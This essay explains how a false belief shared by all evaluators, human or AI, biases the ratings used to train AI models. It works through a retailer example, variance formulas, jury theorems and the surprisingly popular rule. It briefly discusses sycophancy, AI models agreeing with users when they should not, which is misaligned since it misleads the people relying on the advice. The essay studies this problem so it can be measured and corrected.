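# When every evaluator shares the same mistaken belief: consensus error and the rewarding of AI advice

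## How a belief held by all evaluators enters the rating of advice

A consensus error is a false belief held by nearly everyone competent to judge a question. Such errors matter for AI because developers train models partly on the scores that evaluators, who may be people or other AI models, give to their answers. Evaluators tend to give higher scores to advice that agrees with what they already believe. When evaluators disagree, a developer can offset their biases against each other or correct for them statistically. When they all hold the same false belief, advice based on it scores higher than better advice, and the scores look the same as they would if the belief were true.

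### How scores train a model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large body of it, much of it human writing. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Anthropic says that its model Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, got its language capabilities from pretraining on large and varied datasets, and that "substantial post-training" aimed to make it an effective assistant.

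Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a well-known post-training method. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides it into three steps. Developers begin with a model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences, often by asking people which of two answers is better, and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the first model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the first model toward the kind of answer that scores high.

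The evaluators see only a small share of the answers. The reward model applies the patterns it found in their choices to questions they never read, including any tendency to favor answers that agree with their beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats the strength of the last step as adjustable. The stronger a developer makes it, the further the assistant moves from its starting behavior toward high-scoring responses, so a small bias in the scores can produce a large bias in the advice.

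### Why opinion decides the score

A computer can check some answers without anyone's opinion, by running a program against tests or comparing the final line of a calculation with the known solution. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) notes that open-ended questions have too many different good answers for any such rule, and proposes a method in which an AI judge scores the answers against a checklist instead. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI models do on tasks that are easy to check and on tasks that are not.

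Strategic and policy advice is among the tasks that lack a check. Suppose a retailer is losing customers and asks an AI model what to do. Nearly everyone in the trade believes that lower prices bring customers back. One plan follows that belief and cuts prices, while another raises prices and spends the extra money on service. The effect of either plan will take a year or more to appear, and a training run cannot easily wait that long. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, makes the general point that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and gives choosing a new research direction as its example.

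Waiting for results would not show which advice was better, because a plan that nobody adopts has no result. If the retailer raises prices and sales recover, nobody observes what sales would have been after a price cut. Sales may have recovered because a competitor closed, in which case either plan would have appeared to work. Even for forecasts, which can eventually be checked against events, *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) calls outcome-based rewards delayed and noisy, since a lucky guess may be correct and a well-supported forecast wrong.

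So developers ask people who know the field to score the plan as written. Models can also learn directly from such judgment. In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, for example, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on experts' labels to pick out the information in financial documents that matters for investment decisions. The model outperformed leading general models when judged against the experts' choices, but this doesn't show whether an investor who relied on the selected passages would have made more money.

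### The parts of a rating

An evaluator's prior is what they believe about a question before reading the advice. Where possible, researchers state it as a probability. For example, a buyer for the retailer might believe there is a 90 percent chance that lower prices would win customers back. Evaluators can also have priors about things other than the subject of the advice, such as AI itself. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) examined people who checked labels suggested by an AI system. Those with a more favorable view of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected, even though the task had objectively right answers.

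A rating then has three parts:

rating = true quality + shared error + individual error

The plan's true quality is the score it would get from someone who knew how well it would work. Each evaluator's error has two parts. The shared error is the same for all evaluators and equals the pool's average error, so averaging does not remove it, however many evaluators the developer hires. The individual error is the rest. It differs from person to person and shrinks under averaging because positive and negative individual errors offset each other.

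How ratings divide depends on who is in the pool of evaluators. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from preference data. Although the items stayed the same, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

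*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) describes how combining ratings affects different kinds of error. A majority vote cancels out occasional random mistakes. If one evaluator has a consistent leaning, as when a protective parent rates films more strictly than a teenager does, that evaluator's ratings need recalibration, though combining them with ratings from people who lean differently can also work. When the evaluators share a leaning, combining their ratings can amplify it, because a majority vote turns a belief that most of them hold into a label that shows no doubt.

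### Three pools of evaluators

Suppose that on a ten-point scale the retailer's contrary plan, which raises prices, deserves 8 and its conventional plan deserves 6. ("Contrary" here means that almost every available evaluator believes the advice is wrong.) An evaluator who holds the common belief takes two points off the contrary plan and adds two to the conventional one, scoring them 6 and 8. An evaluator who holds the opposite belief makes equal errors in the other direction, scoring them 10 and 4. This example leaves out other individual errors.

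| Pool of 100 evaluators | Contrary plan (deserves 8) | Conventional plan (deserves 6) | Scores after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hold the common belief, 50 the opposite | 8.0 | 6.0 | none needed |
| 80 hold it, 20 the opposite | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.0 and 6.0 |
| All 100 hold it | 6.0 | 8.0 | none available |

The evenly divided pool gets both scores right, although every evaluator in it is off by two points. A developer can recruit such a pool on purpose by choosing evaluators with opposite priors so that their leanings cancel, which is called counterbalancing. In the formula, the whole effect of belief then becomes individual error, which averaging removes.

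With 80 believers and 20 dissenters, the average puts the worse plan ahead, 7.2 to 6.8. Because the data include the dissenters' ratings, a developer who knows who believes what can count each dissenter four times. Both camps then carry equal weight, and the averages return to 8 for the contrary plan and 6 for the worse one. This is a simple case of adjustment, which means estimating how much ratings depend on priors and subtracting that effect. A regression gives the same result. If believers give the common belief a probability of 90 percent and dissenters give it 10 percent, the contrary plan's rating falls from 10 to 6 as the prior rises from 10 to 90 percent, and the line between those points passes through 8 at a prior of 50 percent.

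Psychologists who study educational testing have long corrected scores for strict and lenient examiners. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied such a correction to a set of AI-written and human-written summaries that 15 trained raters had scored from 1 to 7. Their model splits each rating into the quality of the summary, the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the rater. It can separate these because several raters scored the same summaries, or different summaries of the same article. Three raters were consistently lenient and three others mostly severe, and adjusting for this changed the ranking of the systems that had written the summaries. But the model measures each rater's severity relative to the other raters, so it would not have detected an error that all 15 shared, such as scoring every summary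 one point too high.

The unanimous pool gives the contrary plan 6 and the conventional plan 8, the reverse of what they deserve. It has no dissenters to recruit or to count four times, and reweighting the evaluators leaves the averages unchanged. Because every prior is 90 percent, a regression cannot estimate how ratings vary with the prior. An unbiased pool would give the same ratings to two plans that deserved 6 and 8, so the ratings alone cannot reveal the error. An external anchor could reveal it, meaning information about quality that does not come from the evaluators' opinions, such as a trial result, a measured outcome or a checked proof. For example, the retailer could raise prices in some randomly chosen shops, cut them in others, and count the customers.

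The example makes the two remedies look somewhat better than they are, because they recover the true scores only when the two camps err by equal amounts. If dissenters erred by one point instead of two, an even split would give 7.5 and 6.5, which keeps the right plan ahead but halves its lead. With preference votes, an even split would produce a tie even in the original example, because votes don't record that the dissenters saw a gap of six points and the believers a gap of two.

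*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 survey, classifies biased evaluators as a tractable problem, which better selection and training can address, and the inability of humans to judge very hard tasks as a fundamental one. A belief shared by all evaluators fits neither description well. Careful selection doesn't remove it, because every candidate holds the same belief, and the evaluators may be perfectly able to follow the plan's reasoning.

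### When a prior becomes a bias

Priors are still useful to evaluators. The trade's belief in price cuts presumably reflects many price cuts that worked, and an evaluator who ignored it would rate many bad plans highly. If evaluators are well calibrated when they are 90 percent sure, the shared belief is right on 90 of 100 such questions, and marking down contrary advice is a mistake on the other ten. If the belief about prices had been true, the two plans would have deserved 6 and 8, and the unanimous pool's ratings would have contained no error.

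Even a perfectly rational reader should trust a source less when it contradicts a well-founded belief. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, showed that a consumer who is unsure how good a source is will infer higher quality when its reports match prior expectations. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the reader thinks one of them is 80 percent likely. The reader expects a perfect source to report the unlikely answer 20 percent of the time, and a source that is right only 70 percent of the time to report it 38 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3). An unexpected report therefore cuts the odds that the source is the perfect one roughly in half. But if the unlikely answer is true, a perfect source will always report it and will always lose credit for doing so.

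Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, point out that the inference can reverse when the answer is an estimate on a continuous scale. A poorly informed source then stays close to what everyone already thought, so an estimate far from that view is a sign of good information. Evaluators who reason this way would give contrary advice some credit for departing from the common view. But a plan that either affirms or denies a common belief is closer to the two-answer case.

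A prior is thus a bias only on the questions where it is wrong, and the size of its effect on ratings does not show which questions those are. This matters when measuring sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users when they should not. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found that people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one in three collections of human preferences, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this gap came from claims on which the user was right and agreement was the proper response. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators across five countries. The paper recommends more representative pools of annotators and reweighting the data,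 which amount to counterbalancing and adjustment.

### AI judges belong to the pool

Many developers already use AI models as evaluators to reduce costs. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many teams that adopt the method skip human data and rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models. But an AI judge is unlikely to supply the dissent that human evaluators lack, because it has learned from human writing, in which a belief that everyone holds appears as plain fact. Developers may also tune the judge to human ratings. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) calibrates its judge on a few human ratings so that its score approximates the expected human judgment. By the formula above, that judgment is true quality plus shared error, so a better-calibrated judge reproduces both more closely.

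"Every available evaluator" therefore includes AI judges, though how closely a particular judge follows human priors has to be tested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to label which of the users' claims were valid, so that they could separate proper from improper agreement. The grader matched the majority of three human labelers on 275 of 299 items, which is good evidence that it judges as careful people do. But if the labelers and the grader had all shared a false belief, the belief would have passed this check as valid, and agreement with it would have counted as appropriate.

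## Why averaging, counterbalancing and adjustment leave a shared error in place

A short calculation shows how much error is left after averaging, and how little a larger panel can do about it.

### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Suppose J evaluators score the same set of answers to a question. Each evaluator's errors average zero over the answers and have variance σ², which measures their typical size. This leaves out any leaning that raises every answer's score by the same amount, because it cannot change which answer scores highest. The correlation ρ between two evaluators' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in step.

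The error of the average rating is the sum of the J errors divided by J, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by J². The variance of the sum contains σ² once for each evaluator, which makes J times, and ρσ² once for each ordered pair of evaluators, which makes J(J − 1) times. Dividing by J² gives

variance of the average error = σ² (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

As the panel grows, 1/J approaches zero and (J − 1)/J approaches one, so averaging removes the individual error and leaves ρσ², the variance of the shared error.

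Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, restate the formula as an effective panel size, the number of evaluators with unrelated errors whose average would be equally precise:

effective panel size = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Twelve evaluators whose errors correlate at 0.9 count as about 1.1 independent evaluators (12/10.9). A hundred also count as about 1.1, because for a correlation of ρ the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.11 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and derived upper limits on its precision. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine AI models used as judges counted as about 2.2 independent ones.

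Unequal weights do not help, because any weights that add up to one leave the whole shared error in the average.

### A narrower interval around the wrong value

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates an evaluator's lasting bias from the chance variation between one judgment and the next. When 12 evaluators have biases that correlate at 0.9 and independent chance variation, their average is almost as biased as a single evaluator's rating, but its chance variation is only 29 percent as large. A developer who mistakes this stability for accuracy will trust the average too much.

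Confidence intervals can lead to this mistake. An interval computed from the ratings measures how much the average would vary if the developer drew other evaluators from the same pool. It does not capture the shared error, which would be the same in every draw. In the retailer example, the contrary plan deserves 8 and every evaluator takes two points off it. Suppose individual ratings also scatter around 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the developer knows the standard deviation.

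| Evaluators | Typical 95 percent interval | Chance that the interval contains 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 to 8.9 | 73 percent |
| 3 | 4.3 to 7.7 | 36 percent |
| 12 | 5.2 to 6.8 | 0.4 percent |
| 100 | 5.7 to 6.3 | practically none |

With one evaluator, the interval is usually wide enough to include the right score. Hiring 11 more costs money and narrows the interval without removing the shared error, so the interval almost certainly excludes the right score.

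Statisticians can correct a confidence interval for correlated errors, but the correction changes only its width. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), ten AI judges voted on which of two answers was better, for panels of 100 pairs. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent understated the variance by a factor of 2.85. In up to 28 percent of the comparisons, a difference looked statistically significant under that assumption but not under a test that counted each pair of answers once. This stricter test is the right one if the judges' shared mistakes favor one side on some pairs and the other side on others. But if a common belief tilts the votes toward the same side throughout, the test only widens the interval around the same wrong value.

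### Condorcet's theorem when voters share a misleading signal

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the best-known argument for trusting large groups. He considered a group that votes by majority between two alternatives, one of which is correct. He assumed that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct rises toward 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time. This happens because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a very large group settles near 60 percent, which is a majority.

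The result fails without independence. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives an extreme example in which every voter receives the same signal, which indicates the better candidate with probability p, and votes accordingly. The better candidate then wins with probability p, regardless of the number of voters.

Real voters are seldom that uniform, but they often rely on the same facts. In the model in Dietrich and List (2004), *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, votes depend on the truth only through a shared body of evidence. Jurors who hear the same testimony are independent only in how they interpret it. If the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene, every careful juror will take the hair as a sign of guilt, and enlarging the jury adds no evidence. Dietrich and List proved that as the jury grows, its majority verdict converges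 on the one an ideal reader of the evidence would give. That verdict is correct with the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

Suppose the evidence points to the truth in 90 percent of trials, for guilty and innocent defendants alike. Then even a very large jury is right only 90 percent of the time. If guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial, a unanimous vote to convict raises the probability of guilt to 90 percent at most. If a conviction requires 95 percent, even the votes of ten million jurors would not be enough.

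More jurors would help if each brought new, independent evidence, but jurors in a courtroom all hear the same evidence. A retailer's evaluators are in a similar position if they learned the trade from the same textbooks and case histories. They would be more independent if each had tried different prices in their own shop.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a tension between Condorcet's two assumptions, that votes are independent and that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Votes are independent only when we hold fixed everything that influenced all the voters, such as their evidence, their training and their way of framing the question. On some questions these common influences mislead, and each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Adding voters then makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter is right 40 percent of the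 time, the majority of a group of 101 is right only about 2 percent of the time.

If voters are competent more often than not, a larger group still does better on average across questions. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the common influences favor the truth, plus half the probability that they favor neither side. So a developer who replaces one evaluator with a hundred may improve the ratings overall while making evaluators less likely to give a fair score to correct advice that contradicts their shared belief.

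### Why the ratings cannot reveal a shared error

These results still leave open whether a cleverer analysis could find the shared error in the ratings and remove it. Afrin and Shihab proved that no analysis of the ratings alone can. They write each score as true quality, plus an offset that is the same for every answer to the question, plus an error that varies from answer to answer. Now take any function h that gives each possible answer a number. Add h to the true quality of every answer and subtract it from every evaluator's error. The two changes cancel:

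(quality + h) + offset + (error − h) = quality + offset + error

Every score is unchanged. Each evaluator's error has changed by the same amount, so the differences between evaluators are also unchanged. The only condition is that h must average zero over the answers, so that the errors still average zero.

The unanimous pool from the retailer example fits at least three different accounts:

| Account | Contrary plan | Conventional plan |
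|---|---|---|
| Score from every evaluator | 6 | 8 |
| The common belief is false | quality 8, error −2 | quality 6, error +2 |
| The common belief is true | quality 6, error 0 | quality 8, error 0 |
| Neither plan is better | quality 7, error −1 | quality 7, error +1 |

Setting h to −2 for the contrary plan and +2 for the conventional one turns the account in which the belief is false into the one in which it is true. Averages, measures of spread and machine-learning models take the scores as input, so they give the same result whichever account is correct. Rating more plans does not help, because h can take a different value for each new plan.

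A developer may still have reasons to prefer one account, such as the trade's good record on other questions, but those reasons don't come from the ratings. Afrin and Shihab therefore allow two solutions: an external anchor and an additional assumption about how errors arise. An anchor can also contain the shared belief, for example if people who hold it wrote the answer key. The bias is then "silently credited as quality", as *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) puts it.

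Comparing two separate panels does not solve the problem either. A conference may send the same papers to two committees to see how much its decisions depend on who reviews them. Arbuzov points out that two panels agree more when they share a bias, so the bias looks like reliability in such an experiment.

### What disagreement measures

Developers often treat disagreement between evaluators as a warning that a rating is uncertain. Afrin and Shihab worked out what it captures. If each error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, and these parts are independent of one another, then

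variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the average squared distance between the evaluators' scores and their mean. The shared part does not appear in it at all.

A pool of evaluators can therefore agree closely and still be badly wrong. Suppose ten evaluators have a shared error with variance 4 and individual errors with variance 0.25. Their expected disagreement is 0.225, but the variance of their average error is 4.025. If a second pool of ten has no shared error and individual errors with variance 4, its expected disagreement is 16 times as large, but the variance of its average error is 0.4, about a tenth of the first pool's. A developer who sends answers for expert review whenever evaluators disagree would spend the experts' time on the second pool's ratings, which are the better ones.

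*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four AI models from different families on 198 problems from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On six problems, all four models agreed on an answer that the answer key marked as wrong. After inspecting them, the paper counted four of the six as real errors. In one problem, which involved counting revolutions during acceleration, every model set up the count in the same way and got 2,500, while the correct answer was 3,536. Arithmetic slips would have produced four different numbers and drawn attention to the problem, but because the models agreed, only the answer key exposed the mistake.

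### Counterbalancing needs evaluators on both sides

Counterbalancing becomes less precise as dissenters become rarer, because each one carries more weight. In an evenly split pool of 100 evaluators, all 100 count equally in averaging out the remaining individual errors. With 80 believers and 20 dissenters, each dissenter counts four times as much as a believer, and the average is as precise as that of 64 equally weighted evaluators. With 99 believers and one dissenter, half the weight rests on one person, and the precision falls to that of about four evaluators. Any oddity in that person's judgment then strongly affects the result, and someone who rejects a belief the rest of the field holds may be unusual in other ways too.

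The method also works only if developers can find a way to make the error change sign. Some AI judges favor whichever of two answers they see first. A developer can show each pair in both orders, so that the bias helps each answer once and cancels. Many judges also favor longer answers, but swapping the order doesn't cancel that bias because the longer answer is still longer. Arbuzov derives this difference from the averaging formula, in which opposite biases cancel and a shared bias remains in the average.

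A pool of evaluators can therefore be evenly divided on one belief and unanimous on another. Suppose the retailer's evaluators disagree about prices, as before, but all wrongly believe the shops could not find enough good staff to improve their service, so each takes three more points off the contrary plan. Believers now score it 3 instead of 6, and dissenters 7 instead of 10. The average is 5, below the conventional plan's 6, so the worse plan wins even though the pool is evenly divided on prices.

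Adjustment gives the same wrong answer. In a regression on beliefs about prices, the contrary plan's rating falls from 7 to 3 as the prior rises from 10 to 90 percent, and is 5 at a prior of 50 percent. To correct for the belief about staff, the developer would have to think of measuring it and then find evaluators who do not hold it. Disagreement about prices may even falsely reassure the developer, since a pool with two openly opposed camps looks diverse.

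### Adjustment needs variation in priors

Adjustment can sometimes work without a group of evaluators who reject the shared belief, because a regression needs only some differences between the evaluators' priors. In practice those differences have to be large. Suppose 100 evaluators have priors spread evenly between 90 and 99 percent, and their ratings on a ten-point scale scatter around a straight line relating rating to prior, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If a developer extends that line down to a prior of 50 percent, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and a 95 percent interval covers most of the scale. If half the evaluators had priors of 10 percent and the other half 90 percent, the standard error would be 0.15 points.

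Hiring thousands of evaluators would shrink this error. It would not settle what shape the line should have. Suppose the average ratings are known exactly at both ends of the range. Evaluators who are 90 percent sure of the common belief give the contrary plan 6.0 and the conventional plan 8.0, while those who are 99 percent sure give them 5.6 and 8.4. The developer might assume that ratings change in proportion to the probability. It is just as reasonable to assume that they change in proportion to the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, which is a common scale for strength of belief. The two assumptions lead to opposite verdicts at a prior of 50 percent:

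| Assumed curve | Contrary plan | Conventional plan |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in the probability | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Straight line in the log-odds | 6.4 | 7.6 |

This is because the scales measure distance differently. The step from 90 down to 50 percent is more than four times as long as the step from 99 to 90 in probability, but slightly shorter in log-odds. Between 90 and 99 percent, where all the evaluators are, the two curves for each plan never differ by more than about a tenth of a point, so the ratings are little help in choosing between them. Even a pool large enough to detect that difference would show only the curve's shape within this range. A belief might still affect ratings only once people are nearly certain of it, or affect them fully from 60 percent upward.

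This is extrapolation, meaning prediction outside the range of the data. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, proved that inferences depend more on the chosen model the farther they lie from the data. They warned that conclusions from models that fit well can rest on "speculation hidden in convenient modeling assumptions". An adjusted rating for contrary advice has this weakness, because the number the software reports will look like a measurement but come mostly from the choice of curve.

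Evaluators who are 99 percent sure may also differ from those who are 90 percent sure in experience or in the firms they have worked for. Ratings differ by only 0.4 points across this narrow range, so a small effect of such traits could produce the whole difference, and the regression would then wrongly attribute it to the prior.

### Selecting the best of many answers

Training increases the harm from a shared error because it searches for high scores. The simplest kind of search is best-of-K selection, in which a model writes K answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest average rating. This favors answers that the evaluators overrate as well as answers that are good. If all K answers were equally good, the winner would be the one with the largest error in its favor.

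Afrin and Shihab proved a limit on how far this can go. Let v be the variance of the pool's average error, or more exactly a number chosen so that the error's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Apart from any offset that applies to all answers alike, the rating of the selected answer overstates its quality, on average, by at most

√(2v log K)

where log is the natural logarithm. With v = 1 and K = 100, this is about 3.0 points, three times the standard deviation of the average error.

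The selected answer's error cannot exceed the largest of the K errors, so we only need to bound the average of the largest error. For any positive number t, the exponential of t times the largest error is one of the K exponentials, so it is at most their sum. Under the assumption about tails, each term in that sum averages at most exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/t + tv/2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K).

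The variance formula at the start of this section gives v. If each evaluator has error variance 1, averaging 12 evaluators with unrelated errors lowers the bound for 100 answers from 3.0 to 0.9. If their errors correlate at 0.9, the bound falls only to 2.9, and it stays at about 2.9 however many evaluators are added. Arbuzov found a similar floor for a leaderboard of 20 equally good models. One judge overstated the winner by 2.09 on a log-odds scale, and ten judges with unrelated tastes overstated it by 0.66. When the judges' tastes correlated at 0.9, ten judges overstated it by 1.07, and adding more could not reduce this below 0.89.

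The bound on overstatement is a worst case, and typical overstatement is smaller. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of answers, with normally distributed errors, and the average overstatement never exceeded 56 percent of the bound. They also showed that the quality lost by not picking the best available answer is at most twice that bound, and the simulated losses stayed below 12 percent of this larger limit.

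A test with real AI judges gives some idea of how much the errors reduce accuracy. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and one answer per problem was chosen by averaging five judges' scores. The chosen answer was correct for 10 percent of the problems, although about 37 percent had a correct answer among the 32. Averaging five judges beat using a single judge by about three percentage points, but none of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores did detectably better than the plain average. The test covered only one task and a weak model, so the percentages would differ elsewhere.

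The bound rests on two main assumptions about the errors on the answers to a given question. For every weighted combination of the evaluators, the errors must average zero once the common offset is removed, and their tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution. The variances and correlations alone do not guarantee the condition on tails. The errors on different answers need not be independent. If they are independent and normal, the largest error approaches √(2v log K) as K grows, so the formula for the largest error cannot be improved much in that case.

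Afrin and Shihab extended the result to searches that use earlier scores to decide what to try next, provided that the errors on each new answer meet the same conditions given everything that came before. Reinforcement learning can violate these conditions because it changes the model that writes the answers. In the retailer example, an assistant might at first propose contrary and conventional plans equally often. The errors on these plans are −2 and +2, which average zero. Training on the unanimous pool's scores moves the assistant toward conventional plans. Once it proposes only those, its average error is +2. The bound assumes an average of zero, so it does not count those two points.

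## What can be learned without knowing the right answer

The limit that Afrin and Shihab proved applies to a developer who has only the ratings and assumes nothing about how errors arise. A developer can do better by asking evaluators an extra question, looking for contradictions in their verdicts, paying for a few outside measurements, or letting an AI system challenge human judgments. These methods expose some shared errors, but each relies on an assumption that may fail when everyone holds the same false belief.

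### Answers that are more popular than expected

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking people both which answer is right and how they think others will vote. Their "surprisingly popular" rule selects the answer that gets more votes than the average prediction.

The main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes, because they know it as a large, historic city. The capital is Harrisburg, but only a minority know this. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who know about Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predict a high share of yes votes. The actual share is lower than predicted, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

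Prelec and colleagues give a simplified numerical version. Suppose everyone knows that 67 percent of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 95 percent if it were, but nobody knows for certain whether it is. Based on what everyone knows, the odds are 7 to 5 that Philadelphia is the capital. Each person also has a private piece of evidence and votes accordingly. By Bayes' rule, a yes voter is 67 percent sure that Philadelphia is the capital and predicts that 86 percent will vote yes (0.67 × 95 + 0.33 × 67). A no voter is 83 percent sure that it is not and predicts 71 percent. If 67 percent of people actually vote yes, the average prediction is 81 percent, well above the actual share.

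A similar model of a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, produces exactly the same votes and confidence:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| Confidence of no voters | 83 percent | 83 percent |
| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81 percent | 42 percent |
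| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |
| Correct answer | no | yes |

No analysis of the votes and confidence alone could give the right answer to both questions. The predictions distinguish the two questions because each prediction is a weighted average of two numbers, the share of yes votes if yes is true and the share if no is true. The actual share is one of those two numbers. As long as yes votes are more common when yes is true, the actual share is above the average prediction when the answer is yes and below it when the answer is no.

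The rule therefore works only if some people's votes depend on what is true. In the unanimous pool from the retailer example, all 100 evaluators say that lower prices bring customers back. If they predict that 95 percent of the pool will agree, the actual share of 100 percent is higher than predicted, so the rule selects the false belief.

A minority who know the answer isn't enough either. Suppose 10 of the 100 evaluators know it, and the other 90 expect only 5 percent of the pool to dissent. If the ten realize they are only 10 percent of the pool, the average prediction for dissent is 5.5 percent (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5). Actual dissent is higher, at 10 percent, so the rule selects the dissenters' answer. But if the ten believe 80 percent of the pool agrees with them, the average prediction is 12.5 percent and the rule selects the majority's answer. With these numbers, the rule gives the right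 answer only if the ten expect less than 55 percent agreement. In an MIT News article, Prelec said that "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention".

### How well the rule has worked

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions for which people also gave their confidence, it made 24.2 percent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. The improvement over majority voting was 48 percent for state capitals but only 14 percent for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted fairly even splits. If everyone predicts an even split, the rule returns the majority answer.

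The art prices show how the surprisingly popular rule can correct a shared prior. Most works of art sell for low prices, so gallery professionals who don't recognize a piece tend to guess low. The average professional had a 30 percent chance of judging that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel got this right only 10 percent of the time. The professionals all used the same general knowledge about prices, and the majority vote counted that knowledge once for each of them. The rule lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50 percent to about 25 percent.

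Here some professionals did recognize the valuable works. But if the evidence available to everyone is misleading, the rule returns the answer that best fits that evidence, even though it is wrong. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which also applies to jurors who all hear the same misleading testimony.

Forecasts are a harder test, because nobody knows the answer yet. *Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games*, published in 2018, reported that the rule outperformed every alternative at predicting American football results. Lee, Danileiko and Vi later fixed a coding error in that study in a *Corrigendum*, which lowered the rule's score from 174 correct predictions out of 256 to 170, slightly below a simple majority vote among the same self-described experts. In one game, people expected 20 percent of the group to pick the Cleveland Browns, and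 22 percent did. The rule therefore chose the Browns, who lost. The two extra percentage points could have come from knowledge or from something else, such as loyalty to a team, and the rule treats both the same way.

*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three more forecasting studies, whose plans were registered in advance. The researchers used quizzes to identify the participants who knew most about football or politics.

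| Forecasts | Majority correct | Surprisingly popular rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9 percent | 51.4 percent |
| Same games, top quiz scorers | 59.0 percent | 60.2 percent |
| 110 US election races, all participants | 79.1 percent | 80.0 percent |
| Same races, top quiz scorers | 79.6 percent | 82.7 percent |
| 465 basketball games, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9 percent | 67.3 percent |

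The rule did only slightly better than the majority answer among knowledgeable people. For the top scorers on football, the difference was two or three games. The statistical forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight beat the rule in all three studies. In the election study, the rule also did worse than the majority answer among people who rated themselves as extremely knowledgeable, by 71.8 to 77.3 percent.

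Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, asked 720 online participants to order sets of four items in geography, film and art. A version of the rule that compares two items at a time recovered the true order better than conventional voting methods, even when the votes and the predictions were each no better than guesses. This version is closer to how developers collect ratings, since they often ask evaluators to rank several answers.

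### The rule applied to AI judges

AI models seem to lack the kind of minority that the surprisingly popular rule needs. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) combined 125 answers per question from five open models and tried five ways of choosing among them, including this rule. None was consistently more accurate than a single answer. The models were better at predicting what other models would say than at identifying what was true.

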